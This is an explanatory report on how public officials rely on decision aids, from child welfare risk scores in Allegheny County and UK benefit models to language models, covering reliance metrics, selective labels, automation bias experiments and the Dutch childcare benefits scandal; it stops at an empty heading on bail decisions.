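# How public officials rely on AI decision aids, from risk scores to language models

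## Decision aids in public agencies and the people who use them

A decision aid is software that gives officials advice or information about a case but leaves the decision to them. For about a decade, the best-known kind in public agencies has been the risk score, a number computed from past records that estimates the likelihood of a specific outcome for a person or family. More recently, agencies have added language models, AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, draft letters or summarise files. Officials use both when deciding, for example, whether to investigate a family or pay a benefit. Researchers have studied how officials use risk scores for much longer than they have studied how officials use language models, and the older findings may not apply to the newer tools.

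### Front-line officials and their discretion

A child welfare screener takes reports about children, usually by telephone, and decides whether to send each one for investigation (screen it in) or close it (screen it out). A benefit adjudicator applies eligibility rules to a claim. Employment counsellors, called work coaches in British jobcentres, decide what unemployed people must do to keep their benefits and what help they get. Asylum decision-makers judge whether an applicant's account of persecution is credible and meets the legal test for protection, often with little other evidence.

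The standard account of this kind of work is *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a 1980 book by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky started from the fact that rules do not settle most cases. A statute may tell a screener to act on "neglect", but the screener still has to decide whether an empty fridge and a missed doctor's appointment count as neglect. This room for judgment is called discretion. Managers cannot easily remove it, because much of the work happens out of their sight and because the public expects officials to respond to the person in front of them.

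The other half of Lipsky's account is scarcity. Front-line officials never have enough time for everyone, so they ration their attention, sort people into familiar types and put effort into cases that look likely to go well. Over thousands of cases, these shortcuts become the policy that people actually experience, whatever the legislature wrote. Officials therefore have a reason to rely on a decision aid, which offers quick advice on questions that the rules leave open. But the aid also intrudes on a judgment that many of them regard as their own job.

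The workloads are large. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services in Pennsylvania says its child welfare staff make more than 80 intake decisions a day. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays pensions and benefits to around 23 million people, according to the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. People on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, send the department about two million messages a month through online journals. Before an algorithm began flagging the urgent messages, staff did so by hand, which took over 24 hours, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025).

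Work coaches face the same pressure. The number of claimants whom DWP could require to see a coach grew from 2.6 million to 3 million in the year to October 2024, according to National Audit Office figures reported in NEN's *Work coach shortage leads DWP to reduce support for Universal Credit claimants*. DWP had too few coaches for them, so it reduced jobcentre support. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2025), which scrutinises government spending for Parliament, noted that the department had since made such reductions permanent.

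### How a risk score is made and shown

Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016, and researchers have studied it more closely than almost any other score in public administration. It covers reports that Pennsylvania law lets the county either investigate or dismiss, so screeners have real discretion. Before 2016, screeners had no assessment tool and had to search a family's records themselves, without enough time to get through everything. In an April 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners in that earlier period sent nearly half of the lowest-risk cases on for investigation and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Those figures seem to measure risk by the model's own ranking, so they show how much screeners differed from the model but do not by themselves show that the screeners were wrong.

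Developers built the score from nearly 77,000 referrals made from 2010 to 2014, long enough ago for the county to know what later happened to the children. For each referral, they assembled some 800 features from administrative data, such as earlier referrals to child welfare, using only information available when the screener made the decision. They then used a statistical procedure to find the features that best predicted the outcome. The county applies the resulting formula to each new report. The screener checks the names against the county's data warehouse, adds any missing household members, and runs the tool, which returns a number from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest).

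Someone has to choose which outcome a risk score predicts, and that choice determines what the score means. The Allegheny score estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a more serious and clearer event, but it still depends on courts and agencies acting, so if a child came to harm and no official noticed, the case would appear in the data as one that went well.

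Most American agencies that assess risk formally use manual instruments, in which a worker fills in a short form. Agencies in about two thirds of states use a version of one of these, Structured Decision Making. In a California comparison that the county cites, 74.9% of the children whom a computed score put in the top 7% for risk went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the manual form rated highest. The gap is wide, but the county is defending its own tool, and the comparison does not include screeners' judgment.

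Screeners sometimes see a label instead of the score. The label is "high-risk protocol" if the score is 18 or above and the household includes a child under 16, and "low-risk protocol" if the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven. Either label also sets a default in the software, to screen in or to screen out, which intake supervisors can override and regularly do. In all other cases, the screener sees the score and no default. If the county decides to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score.

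The score is based on administrative records, which do not yet include what the caller has just described. Suppose one neighbour calls about a child who often comes to school without lunch, and another calls the same day about a child with a burned hand. If both calls concern the same household, with the same people and history, the tool uses the same information for both, and only the screener has heard how they differ. Screeners therefore sometimes have good reason to depart from the score, but these departures are hard to judge from the records alone.

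### What language models do for an agency

A language model is also statistical, but it is built from text. During training, software adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. Further training on sample answers and ratings of its replies makes the model follow instructions. When an official types a question, the model generates a reply one word or piece of a word at a time, based on the question and the text it has already produced. Many agencies add a search step, in which software first finds relevant passages in official guidance or a case file and supplies them to the model with the question. The official can then check the reply against these passages, though some sentences may still disagree with them.

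Agencies use language models to answer questions about rules, draft documents and summarise files. Guidance on benefits fills many volumes, but a caseworker can ask a model whether a student loan counts as income and get a paragraph in reply. A model can also write the first version of a decision letter or a note of a home visit, which the official then edits and signs. It can reduce a long asylum interview, or ten years of records on a family, to a page or two. A summary saves time only to the extent that the official does not read the original, so of the three uses, summarising puts the most distance between the official and the evidence.

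Studies of government often use the single word "AI" for all of these systems. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, point out that a system that makes suggestions might produce one risk score or several paragraphs of text, and that the two differ in ways that affect how an agency can govern them. They propose five classes: software with hand-written rules, two kinds of model that learn from data, general-purpose systems such as language models, and agents. Of the recent, highly cited papers they checked against this scheme, 41% drew conclusions too general for the system studied, and 31% used one type of system to motivate the work but studied another. Readers of a claim about how officials treat "AI advice" should therefore check which kind of advice the officials received.

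### Advising and deciding

Lawyers distinguish automated decision-making that has human input from automated decision-making that has none. Counsel's *Good decision making* draws this distinction for welfare benefits, and legal duties of human review often depend on it. Decision aids fall into the first category. The best-known example of the second comes from Michigan's unemployment insurance agency.

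In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants had reported with what employers had reported. When the two did not match, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the software issued a finding of fraud and demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the sum. For nearly two years, many of these findings went out without any employee looking at the case. When the state later reviewed some 22,000 findings that the software had made alone, it found that 93% were wrong. In those cases the software made the decision itself instead of advising staff, so the errors did not come from staff relying too much on its advice. Rystrøm and colleagues treat this shift of discretion from caseworkers to code as typical of rule-based systems.

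DWP's Universal Credit Advances Model only advises staff. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives, and some of these requests are fraudulent. The model, trained on past fraud, gives each request a risk score and flags those above a threshold. An employee then decides every flagged request. According to DWP's official published record, this employee does not see the risk rating or learn that the model sent the case, so they cannot simply follow the score. By the time Trendall (2026) examined the model's record in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, staff had turned down about 7,000 flagged requests. The model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years and needed retraining.

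Advising and deciding are harder to separate in practice than on paper. When a case in Allegheny County falls under the "high-risk protocol," the family is investigated unless a supervisor overrides the default. A model that only selects cases for review also affects outcomes, because staff cannot find errors in claims they never open.

### Where the tools stand in late 2026

By 2024, child welfare scores had spread from Allegheny County to Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado. Benefit agencies have adopted decision aids more slowly than public debate might suggest. In October 2025, the UK Department for Work and Pensions had one machine learning model in operation and four more in development or testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

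In November 2026 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a new model that identifies Universal Credit claims for review. DWP says that the model only helps to select cases and that staff will make all decisions, but researchers warn that it could put some claimants at a disadvantage. The model feeds a programme called Targeted Case Review. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time reviewers, some of them working for a contractor, and reports that over a million claims have been reviewed since 2022.

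The test is a change from December 2024, when a minister, Andrew Western, told Parliament that the department did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select these cases (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, 2024). In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how the results differed between protected groups. The reply, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no such figures and said that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with the test, because DWP does not class claim reviews as fraud investigations. Reviewers ask for evidence, look for unreported changes and correct the claim, though a claimant who has to produce the documents may see little difference between a review and an investigation.

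Newer assistants for caseworkers are mostly at an earlier stage. *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* (Horton, 2026) described a casework assistant meant to help DWP staff make benefit decisions faster and more accurately. In May 2026 it was still a proposal, with £50,000 of technical support to bring it closer to use. The National Audit Office found in October 2026 that AI already helps keep child maintenance payments flowing elsewhere in the department. When asked what percentage of child maintenance cases staff handle with help from AI, ministers replied in UK Parliament's *Children* (2026) that DWP does not hold the figure and that caseworkers remain accountable for every decision.

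## What reliance means and how it is measured

Reliance is the degree to which advice changes what a person decides. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat it as observable behaviour, distinct from feelings about the adviser. Determining whether a screener relied on a score requires knowing what the same screener would have decided without it, which most offices do not record.

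### Trust, use, agreement and compliance

Trust is a belief about how good the advice is, and people do not always act in line with it. A caseworker with a low opinion of a chatbot may still paste its answer into a letter when short of time, and one who thinks highly of a risk score may set it aside because a caller described a burn. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

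Using a tool means opening it. Where procedure requires screeners to run a score, all of them use the tool, including those who decided before seeing the score.

Agreement means that the final decision matches the advice, for whatever reason. Before 2016, Allegheny County's screeners often made the choice that the model's ranking would have favoured, but they could not have relied on the score because they had no access to it.

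Compliance means doing what a rule or a default requires. A screener may think a family is fine and still leave the "high-risk protocol" default in place, because asking a supervisor to override it takes time. The record looks the same as if the score had persuaded the screener, but a bad result would need a different remedy. Training might change the screener's judgment, but only a new rule would change the compliance. Schemmer and colleagues note that earlier studies used "compliance", "utilization" and "acceptance" to mean much the same thing, how much advice people end up following.

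### Measuring a change of mind

Psychologists who study advice usually ask a person for an estimate, show them someone else's, and then ask again. The standard measure, which Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, set out, is

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a screener puts the chance of a child's removal at 20%, sees a computed figure of 60% and settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it. A few people move away from the advice or overshoot it, which gives values below 0 or above 1.

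A meta-analysis that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. That is usually too low, because averaging two equally accurate people's estimates tends to cancel some of the error. Most of that research used students and trivia questions. Family doctors who saw an algorithm's estimate of cancer risk for realistic but hypothetical patients gave it a weight of 0.54, and contestants playing for real money on a Norwegian game show gave their advisers a weight of 0.58. The weights tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, so an office average of 0.39 could come from some workers who copy the tool and others who ignore it.

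Many official decisions are yes or no. For these, researchers use the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopted the advice. It leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these can't show reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance this way, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from one's own.

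The switch fraction does not distinguish good changes of mind from bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues therefore split it into two shares:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first judgments corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgments that met right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first judgments kept despite wrong advice / all right first judgments that met wrong advice

An experiment tested these measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants judged each review, saw an AI verdict and judged again. Those who saw only the verdict corrected 30% of their wrong judgments when the advice was right and kept 72% of their right ones when it was wrong. A second group, who also saw which words had driven the verdict, corrected 39% and kept 69%. The rise in corrections was barely statistically significant, and the other difference was not significant. Average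 trust was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change.

To get from reliance to the quality of decisions takes one more formula. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that a yes-or-no decision can turn out right in only two ways: the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. Let a be the aid's accuracy, p the person's accuracy when the advice is right, and q their accuracy when it is wrong. Then

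aided accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × q

The same formula works for a chatbot's answers about benefit rules, as long as someone can mark them right or wrong. It also explains why we learn so little from the rate at which people follow advice. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an aid that is right in seven cases out of ten and a person who follows it in seven out of ten. All ten decisions are right if the person rejects exactly the three wrong recommendations, but only four are right if the person follows those three and rejects three correct ones.

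### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Two hypothetical offices each handle 100 referrals with the same aid, which recommends screening each referral in or out and is right in 80 cases. Screeners write down a first judgment before they see the recommendation, and someone knows the right answer to every case.

In the north office, screeners' first judgments are right in 70 of the 80 referrals where the aid is right, and in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong. Screeners therefore disagree with the aid at first in 20 referrals. They switch to its recommendation in five of those, which corrects four errors and introduces one.

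Screeners in the south office are less experienced. Their first judgments are right in 50 of the 80 cases the aid gets right and in 10 of the 20 it gets wrong, so they disagree with the aid in 40 cases. They switch to the aid's answer in 25 of these, which corrects 18 wrong judgments and overturns seven right ones.

| Measure | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| First judgments that were right | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
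| Final decisions that match the aid (agreement rate) | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Switch fraction | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Wrong first judgments corrected by right advice | 4 of 10 (40%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Right first judgments kept against wrong advice | 9 of 10 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Accuracy when the advice is right (p) | 74 of 80 (92.5%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Accuracy when the advice is wrong (q) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
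| Aided accuracy | 83% | 71% |

The agreement rate alone would not show a manager that the offices treated the aid differently. In the north office, 80 of the 85 matches existed before anyone saw the advice, compared with 60 in the south. Weight of advice adds nothing in this example. If screening out counts as 0 and screening in as 1, each disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, and the average is the switch fraction.

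Real professionals show a similar pattern. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of medical diagnosis. The clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but how much agreement rose between first judgment and final decision varied widely between studies.

The last row of the table follows from the formula: 0.8 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.83 for the north office, and 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71 for the south. Screeners in the north correct nine of the aid's errors and reject six of its correct recommendations, so they do better than both the aid alone and their own first judgments, which researchers call complementarity. The south office improves on the 60% accuracy of its first judgments but would have reached 80% by always following the aid.

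The formula also shows that an office loses p − q points of accuracy for each point the aid loses. If the aid fell from 80% to 60%, the south office would lose 14 points and the north 9.5. This assumes that p and q stay the same, but they may change. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people soon rely too much on automation that performs well and too little on automation that often fails.

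In each office there are also ten referrals where the screener and the aid are both wrong from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, compare how researchers classify such cases. An older approach counts them as overreliance, meaning accepting wrong advice, if the final decision is also wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because the advice changed nothing. The north office therefore has either one case of overreliance or eleven. Leaving them out fits the definition of reliance better, but it can miss a real harm. An unsure screener who would have made one more phone call may skip it when the aid agrees.

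### Too much reliance or too little

Researchers also disagree about when an office relies too much. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three possible tests, and the two offices get a different set of verdicts from each:

- People accept advice more often than the aid is right. Both offices fail, since 85% is more than 80%.
- People accept wrong advice more often than right advice. Neither office fails, although the south office accepts both at exactly the same rate, 85%.
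- People give up right judgments for wrong advice more often than they correct wrong judgments with right advice. Only the south office fails, at 70% against 60%.

Guo and colleagues would reach a fourth verdict, that the south office relies too little. In the 40 cases where its screeners and the aid disagree, the aid is right 30 times, but the screeners follow it only 25 times. The paradox arises because the usual definition doesn't separate following the aid too often or too rarely overall from failing to tell good advice from bad. If the screeners had switched to the aid's answer the same number of times, but only where it was right, the office would have decided 85 referrals correctly instead of 71. Five more such switches would bring it to 90. Most of its loss therefore comes from failing to tell good advice from bad, at least if the files contain enough to show which recommendations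 are wrong. Telling these screeners to be more sceptical of the aid overall would probably make their decisions worse.

Experimental results also need careful interpretation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of cases in which people handled advice correctly by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that the explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without (40%).

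All of these measures assume that the advice is a single answer or number. But a language model's reply may contain six claims, of which the caseworker accepts four. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest measuring how much of a model's text remains in the final version and whether people click through to the sources. These measures are closer to how people work with text, but the first can't distinguish a caseworker who checks a good draft carefully and keeps all of it from one who keeps it without reading it.

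### What agency records leave out

Unlike the two offices' records, real ones usually contain the score and the final decision but no first judgment, so an analyst can calculate agreement and little else. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people asked to record a first judgment may anchor on it, which makes them less open to the advice than they would be in ordinary work. Most of what researchers know about changes of mind comes from experiments that do ask for one, and in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, not professionals in the field.

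When a tool is optional, comparing decisions made with and without it can mislead, because workers choose when to use it. If caseworkers open a chatbot only when a question stumps them, the decisions they make with it will contain more errors than the ones they make alone, even if the chatbot helps every time. If the most careful workers are the ones who consult it, the comparison can instead make the chatbot look more helpful than it is.

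Outcomes are missing too, and not at random. When a screener closes a referral, no investigator visits, and the county may never learn whether the child was safe unless someone reports the family again. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier human decision determines which cases have a known outcome, or "label". *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives child welfare as an example, since some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, can be seen only in cases that screeners send on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that judges create the same gap when they detain defendants before trial, because nobody can see whether those people would have come back to court.

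Say an office investigates 60 of 100 referrals, and courts later remove children in 12 of those cases. If staff had investigated all 100, the number of removals could have been anything from 12 to 52. A critic who says screeners were wrong to close 20 high-scoring referrals is relying on outcomes that nobody observed. Even the 60 known outcomes are hard to interpret, because an investigation can bring help that keeps a child at home. When a high-scoring referral doesn't lead to a removal, the prediction may have been wrong or the help may have worked.

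The gap affects the score as well as its evaluation. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, a model that learns only from screened-in cases estimates how likely an outcome is among people a human was already worried about, not among everyone callers report.

If the records contain everything relevant that the screener knew, an analyst can estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases that went forward. But the records may not capture everything the screener heard on the call. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives single estimates only by assuming that nothing relevant is missing from the records; without that assumption, the data narrow the answer to a range. Another approach, which *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested in simulations,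 substitutes expert opinion for the missing outcomes where nearly all experts agree. It did better than the alternatives in all but one scenario, though it would carry any bias the experts share into the model.

### Three designs that supply a comparison

Researchers can sometimes recover the missing comparison by using cases where something other than the worker's choice determined what advice appeared. The most reliable way is to randomly assign access to the tool, either by worker or by referral. The two groups are then alike on average, so researchers can use decisions from the group without advice in place of the first judgments that nobody recorded.

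When a lottery decides which workers are offered the tool, the analyst compares everyone who was offered it, including those who never opened it, with everyone who was not. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect. If the offer raises accuracy by four points and 40% of workers open the tool, the effect among those who opened it is 4 / 0.4 = 10 points, provided that nobody else had access and the offer did not affect the workers who ignored it. A lottery shows the average effect but not which decisions changed, and it fails if workers share scores with colleagues who were not offered the tool. It also does not show what happened to children in closed cases, so randomised trials in child welfare need an outcome that exists for every child, such as hospital records of injuries.

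A second design uses thresholds in the display. For example, Allegheny County's "high-risk protocol" label can appear at a score of 18 but not at 17. Families just above and just below the threshold should be similar, so a sudden jump in the screen-in rate at 18 probably comes from the label and its default. Because whole-number scores are coarse, it is better to compare families by their underlying probabilities, which are nearly equal just on either side of the threshold. The design also requires that screeners be unable to move a family across the threshold, for instance by leaving out a household member. Even then, the result applies only to the label and its default and doesn't show how screeners treat scores far from the threshold, such as 5.

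A third comparison is possible when software accidentally displays the wrong score, as happened for a time in Allegheny County, and the agency can later work out the right one. For example, two families might both have a correct score of 10, while the screen shows 10 for the first and 16 for the second. The displayed score influenced screeners if they investigate families like the second more often, but not if they investigate both kinds equally often. Because no agency should deliberately show screeners wrong scores for real families, these faults offer a rare chance to see how officials handle wrong advice at work. The comparison is unreliable if the fault mostly affects families who also differ in ways screeners can see, such as having incomplete records.

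### When the score and the law ask different questions

"Appropriate reliance" usually means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires a standard for which advice was right. For a risk score, researchers tend to use the recorded outcome that the score predicts. *Ground(less) Truth* distinguishes this proxy from the outcome that decision-makers care about. The legal question may concern something different from both.

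Suppose a statute tells screeners to investigate if the caller's account, taken as true, would amount to abuse or neglect. The Allegheny score predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal within two years. A neighbour reports that a boy goes to school in a dirty coat. His family has a long history with the county, and the score is 19. The screener closes the report because a dirty coat is not neglect. Fourteen months later one of his parents is arrested, and a judge removes him from home. The prediction and the screener's legal judgment were both correct, but a study that graded decisions by whether the child was later removed would count this one as underreliance, meaning the rejection of correct advice.

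A few such cases can reverse the assessment of a whole office. In the south office, screeners kept their own judgment 12 times against recommendations that the answer key marked as right. Suppose the key was based on later removals, and the screener had answered the legal question correctly in eight of those 12 cases. Correcting the key for those eight cases, without changing any screener's decision, lowers the aid's accuracy from 80% to 72% and raises the office's from 71% to 79%. The share of correct first judgments that screeners kept against wrong advice rises from 30% to 61%. Under the corrected key, the office is more accurate than both the aid and its own first judgments, which were right 68% of the time.

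Supporters of risk scores can fairly reply that a high chance of removal suggests something is badly wrong in a family, even if the current call is trivial, and that some laws let screeners consider a family's history. The legal question also has no existing set of correct answers. Someone has to create one, perhaps by asking experienced reviewers to judge each file without seeing the score, and those reviewers may share the screeners' blind spots. These are good reasons to treat the score as evidence, but not to count every departure from it as a mistake. Studies of overrides would be easier to interpret if they graded decisions against both the predicted outcome and the legal question, because some apparent errors may be correct answers to the legal question.

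## Accepting wrong advice, and accepting it more readily about some groups

One reason officials accept wrong advice is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an official sends a family for investigation because of a mistakenly high score, even though the file contains nothing alarming. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a benefit official approves a fraudulent claim because no warning appeared.

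### From cockpits to offices

Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s through research on aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, described a simpler version with 80 students. Half had an aid that told them when to respond to events on their gauges and map, and half had only the instruments. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

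The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 among students without it. The aid also gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. The aid still raised the overall share of correct responses from about 84% to 89%, because it was usually right.

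In a second experiment, neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction reduced the errors. Teaching students about both types of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not affect omission errors.

Skitka then asked whether people had failed to check the gauges, or had checked them and believed the computer anyway. In three written scenarios, about a plane, a car and a nuclear plant, students read what the computer and the gauges each indicated and how often each was right. They showed no overall preference for the computer, so the errors in the simulator probably came from not checking the gauges. This matters for the main experiments on public decisions because they also showed participants the contrary evidence.

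### Three Dutch experiments

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people in the Netherlands to act as board members of a hypothetical secondary school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens could plausibly face such a choice.

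Participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. One evaluation was positive, one mixed and one negative. The scores were 8, 6 and 4, and the 4 never went to the teacher with the negative evaluation. Anyone who dropped the lowest-scoring teacher therefore had to disregard written evidence that a colleague was worse. All participants read that the score was 95% accurate. The researchers told a random half that an algorithm had produced it and the other half that consultants had.

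| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Dropped the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Dropped her when the score came from human experts | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Dropped her when she had a Dutch name | (all names Dutch) | 8.6% | 8.3% |
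| Dropped her when she had a Moroccan name | (all names Dutch) | 12.3% | 5.0% |

The last two rows cover only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in study 2 and 1,203 in study 3.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert when the same evidence contradicts both, which would be one form of automation bias. None of their studies showed this. The differences in the first two were small enough to be chance, and in the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow a human expert. Any bias in the first two studies was modest at most. Across the two, 10.5% of people followed the expert, and the data are compatible with up to about 15% following the algorithm.

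But the studies do not show how much either source influenced people, because every participant saw a score. As a rough comparison, 11.1% of people with an algorithmic score in the first two studies dropped the lowest-scoring teacher, while 9.0% dropped the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Carelessness or personal taste may explain much of both figures, in which case the score influenced very few people.

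The task also had no right answer, so following the score was not necessarily overreliance. Someone who believed the 95% figure had a good reason to follow the score. About 80% of participants in the first two studies instead dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation, which a critic could call underreliance.

People can therefore describe the same results in opposite ways, depending on how they define automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, without comparing that reliance to reliance on human advice. Under that definition, the studies neither establish the bias nor rule it out. They support the narrower conclusion that people who saw contrary evidence next to the score did not follow the score more because an algorithm had produced it. The studies did not test omission errors,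 because the task contained no problem that the score could fail to flag.

### Does a stereotype make advice more persuasive?

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. Studies 2 and 3 tested for it by changing the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. For a random half of participants, that teacher was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes.

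In study 2, about 47 of 383 people dropped the teacher when she had a Moroccan name, and about 35 of 409 did when she had a Dutch one. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count the result as significant because they had registered their prediction in advance, and a test that counts only gaps in the predicted direction gives 4%. That choice is legitimate, but the evidence is thin, and the gap was no longer significant when they left out people who had misread the task.

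Most of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. In that group, 12.9% dropped the teacher with the Moroccan name and 6.2% the one with the Dutch name. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The study was too small to show that the two gaps really differed, but it provides very little direct evidence that people follow *algorithms* selectively.

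The design is also weak because it gave the Moroccan name only to the teacher with the lowest score. Participants would have produced the same result if they were more willing to drop a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score. Separating this plain discrimination from selective adherence would require a version in which she scores 8. If stereotypes affect how people use advice, participants should give less weight to a high score for her than for a colleague with a Dutch name.

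The gap reversed in study 3, where civil servants were significantly less likely to drop the teacher with the Moroccan name, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the reversal to a scandal at the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits. The authority used a self-learning algorithm to pick out high-risk applications, partly by nationality, and employees then checked them by hand. Officials wrongly accused families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up. A parliamentary report called *Unprecedented Injustice* came out in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021, shortly before the survey of civil servants began on 2 February.

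The Dutch data protection regulator had already found that the tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator later fined the authority €2.7 million, as DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reported.

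Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also see the scandal as an example of selective adherence, since officials probably did not override flags that matched their stereotypes. The regulator found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations discriminated, but this does not show that officials accepted flags more readily for some families than for others. In a related case about a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, an internal investigation found that tax office staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Staff who follow such an instruction are complying with a rule and would discriminate even without an algorithm.

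Some of the survey answers fit the idea that the scandal changed civil servants' behaviour. Of those surveyed, 63% knew that public bodies use algorithms, and a third of the whole sample named the scandal as an example. Among the 498 who did not know, the gap between algorithm and expert was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and no longer significant. But this compares the sources of the score, not the teachers' names, and people who follow news about algorithms may differ from others in many ways.

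Civil servants may also have answered in a way that made them look fair. A panel linked to the government had invited them, and the scandal had just shown how serious the consequences of discrimination could be. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this possible but think a sincere change of attitude more likely. The data cannot separate the two explanations, but only a sincere change could lead officials to treat real claimants better.

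Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt another possible explanation, that professional training protects civil servants from prejudice, because other studies have found discrimination among highly educated professionals. The civil servants were also older than the citizens in study 2 (55 on average, compared with 47), more often had higher education (71% against 49%) and included fewer women (28.5% against 48%). In study 2, none of these traits detectably changed the effect of the name, but the sample may have been too small to detect a moderate change. The civil servants' task was slightly different too. The lowest-scoring teacher always had the best written evaluation, and the survey had no attention check.

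Chance could explain the result of study 2 taken by itself, but probably not the whole swing between the two studies. Since the participants, the panel and the political situation all changed between the studies, the experiments cannot show which change mattered. Surveying ordinary citizens again in February 2021 would have helped. If their results had also reversed, that would have pointed to the scandal rather than to something about civil servants.

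### Unequal use of scores in bail decisions

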